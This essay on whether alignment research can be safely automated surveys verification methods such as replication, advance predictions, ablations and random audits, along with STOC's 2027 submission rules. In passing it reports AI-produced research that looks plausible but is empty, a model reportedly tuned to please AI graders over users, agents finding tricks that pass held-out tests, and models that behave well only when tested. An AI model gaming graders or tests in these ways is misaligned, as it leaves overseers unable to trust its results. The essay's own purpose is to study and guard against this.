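The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He separates empirical work, such as experiments on how training changes a model, from conceptual work, such as arguments about how future systems might behave. People can evaluate experiments much as they do in other sciences. If AI systems do many of those experiments, they should produce better ways to supervise AI and to see how it reaches its conclusions. People could then use those methods to evaluate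 the conceptual work.

Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. In Anthropic's August study, agents reduced ten measurable faults in small models, and independent audits mostly confirmed the improvement. The second part is largely untested. Nobody has shown that progress on measurable faults gives people a way to judge arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

Critics expect the parts of alignment research that are hard to check to remain hard. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues take this view in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Baig and colleagues cite that paper for the point that many safety questions have no clear measure of progress. In 2024, Geoffrey Irving and others described a related problem, which they called automation collapse. If people trust an AI-designed safety method only because it passes their tests, they can't be more confident in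 the method than in the tests, which they still have to design themselves.

One fear is that AI systems will produce plausible research with nothing in it. The InnovationEval write-ups are good evidence that this can happen. People caught the problems only by going through the work in detail, which they may not have time to do for thousands of papers. The problem gets worse if a model learns to write for an AI judge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports a personal impression, not a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

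The other fear is of undetected errors, which are harder to study because nobody can count them directly. Researchers can sometimes estimate their number from how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Suppose one reviewer finds ten errors and another finds eight, including four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer's eight errors are also 40% of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. Together the two found 14, so about six remain undetected.

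Two reviewers' lists of errors can be used to estimate how many errors remain only if the reviewers miss errors independently. If both overlook the same kinds of error, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two copies of one model would therefore be a poor choice, and so would two people trained in the same tradition. The specialists who relied on Noel Baker's false step for half a century may have shared such training.

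### Ngo's test for a breakthrough

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed judging alignment ideas by whether someone can explain the central insight in a compelling way. Even listeners who aren't convinced that the idea solves the problem should be able to see that it would be a major insight if true, as they can with Darwin's explanation of evolution or Einstein's claim that time is relative. Ngo points out that computer scientists are already suspicious of any claimed proof of P ≠ NP, a famous open problem, if its author can't outline how it gets past the known obstacles.

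Ngo went through the main alignment proposals of the time and found none with an insight strong enough for the hardest version of the problem. He considered, for example, the idea behind the off-switch game, that uncertainty about people's preferences makes a system willing to accept correction. Ngo thinks that optimising for general intelligence tends to push systems towards misalignment. If so, researchers without a strong idea to guide them are more likely to arrive at a proposal whose flaw they can no longer see than to find a real exception to this tendency. He wants researchers to state which part of a proposal is meant to solve the hard part of the problem.

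One reply was that this test would reject good ideas too early. Many great discoveries depended on intermediate steps that were clumsy or wrong, and looked compelling only after people had worked out the rest. Ngo welcomed the objection and had already mentioned Turing machines as a possible counterexample, because someone meeting them for the first time might reasonably wonder whether they were just a complicated mess. Another reader suggested, as a compromise, applying the test when someone claims a breakthrough but not when researchers are choosing what to explore.

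A different reply was that alignment is engineering. People reached space by improving and combining many components, without one special insight, so asking which part solves the hard problem may be a mistake. The objection is fair if engineers can test the whole system. Rocket engineers could see when a launch failed, but a model that behaves well only during tests will look like a success.

The mathematical cases support the suggested compromise. Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that nobody could explain, and two calculations were enough to confirm it. So a hard problem can be solved without a compelling insight if something else can confirm the answer. Otherwise, people have to rely much more on the explanation, and Baker's theorem shows that a wrong explanation can persuade experts.

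### What STOC asks of its authors

Theoretical computer scientists can often check a result conclusively, but they are running short of people who understand the results. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

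Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as recent editions received.

The limit of five reduces the demand on reviewers' time, and the video requires at least one author to show some understanding of the work before reviewers consider it. Lance Fortnow reports that a group of faculty in the field is urging a similar approach to hiring. Under their proposal, committees would consider at most three works that a candidate has written since July 2026, plus any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

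It is too early to know whether the rules work. Someone could rehearse a clear explanation without understanding the proof, and a clear video doesn't show that the proof is correct. Alignment researchers face the same surge in papers with weaker ways to check them, so they have more reason to be selective about which papers get their attention, and choosing badly would do more harm.

### Checks to borrow

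**Independent replication** has the strongest record. For example, separate programs confirmed the calculations behind the four-colour theorem. In machine learning, replication also directly corrects for choosing a lucky run. If a method has no effect and scores typically vary by about one point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will show an average gain of almost two points, while the average of 20 new runs will show almost none.

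Replication on the same benchmark does not narrow the specification gap. If a method has taught a model to recognise the test, every team that repeats the test will get the same misleading result. The second team should therefore write its own tests, preferably with help from a different model. There is good evidence that this catches lucky results and programming mistakes, but less evidence that it catches a wrong assumption that the whole field shares.

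**Predictions made in advance** can expose a wrong explanation. Suppose a new training method cuts how often a model agrees with users' false claims from 60% to 20%. The model may have learned to keep its own answer when users dispute it, or merely to contradict people. Only the second explanation predicts that it will also agree less often with users who are right. Researchers should choose a test for which rival explanations predict different results, and write down which result they expect before running it.

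Mathematics provides good evidence for this. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer tested their pattern on curves whose ranks they already knew, and a rule found from nine doubly saturated graphs held for all the later sizes. The evidence from alignment is weaker. In April, Anthropic's agents found tricks that also worked on the held-out problems, so new test cases need to differ from the original ones in ways that would make a trick fail.

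Researchers can record predictions about their own studies too. Before the runs that Kirgis and colleagues organised, 12 coauthors gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, according to MINT Research. Nine of 11 also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which didn't happen. Without that record, they could easily have believed afterwards that they had expected the failures to come from poor judgement.

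Requiring researchers to explain why a method works helps reviewers decide what to test, but there is only weak evidence that this requirement alone improves research. The agents in InnovationEval gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that barely worked. A better rule would require an experiment that removes the supposed mechanism. If a method gains ten points and still gains nine without the part that supposedly explains the gain, the explanation is mostly wrong. A person should also be able to answer questions about the work, because this is harder to fake than a prepared text.

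**Access to the full record** matters because a paper can leave out the most important facts. Epoch's researchers learned about the lucky runs from the agents' transcripts, not from their conclusions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on an AI reviewer's score alone, and identifies three kinds of failure that reviewers can find when they also inspect the materials behind a paper. Reviewers should have the code, the data and a list of every run, including the failures. Only a few studies support this, but they found specific errors, and keeping the records takes little effort.

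Reading all those records takes time, but reviewers can save some of it by checking a random sample in full, without telling anyone in advance which projects it will include. If 5% of 1,000 automated papers have a serious flaw, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Finding one would be enough to warn people about the whole batch, provided the reviewers can recognise the flaw.
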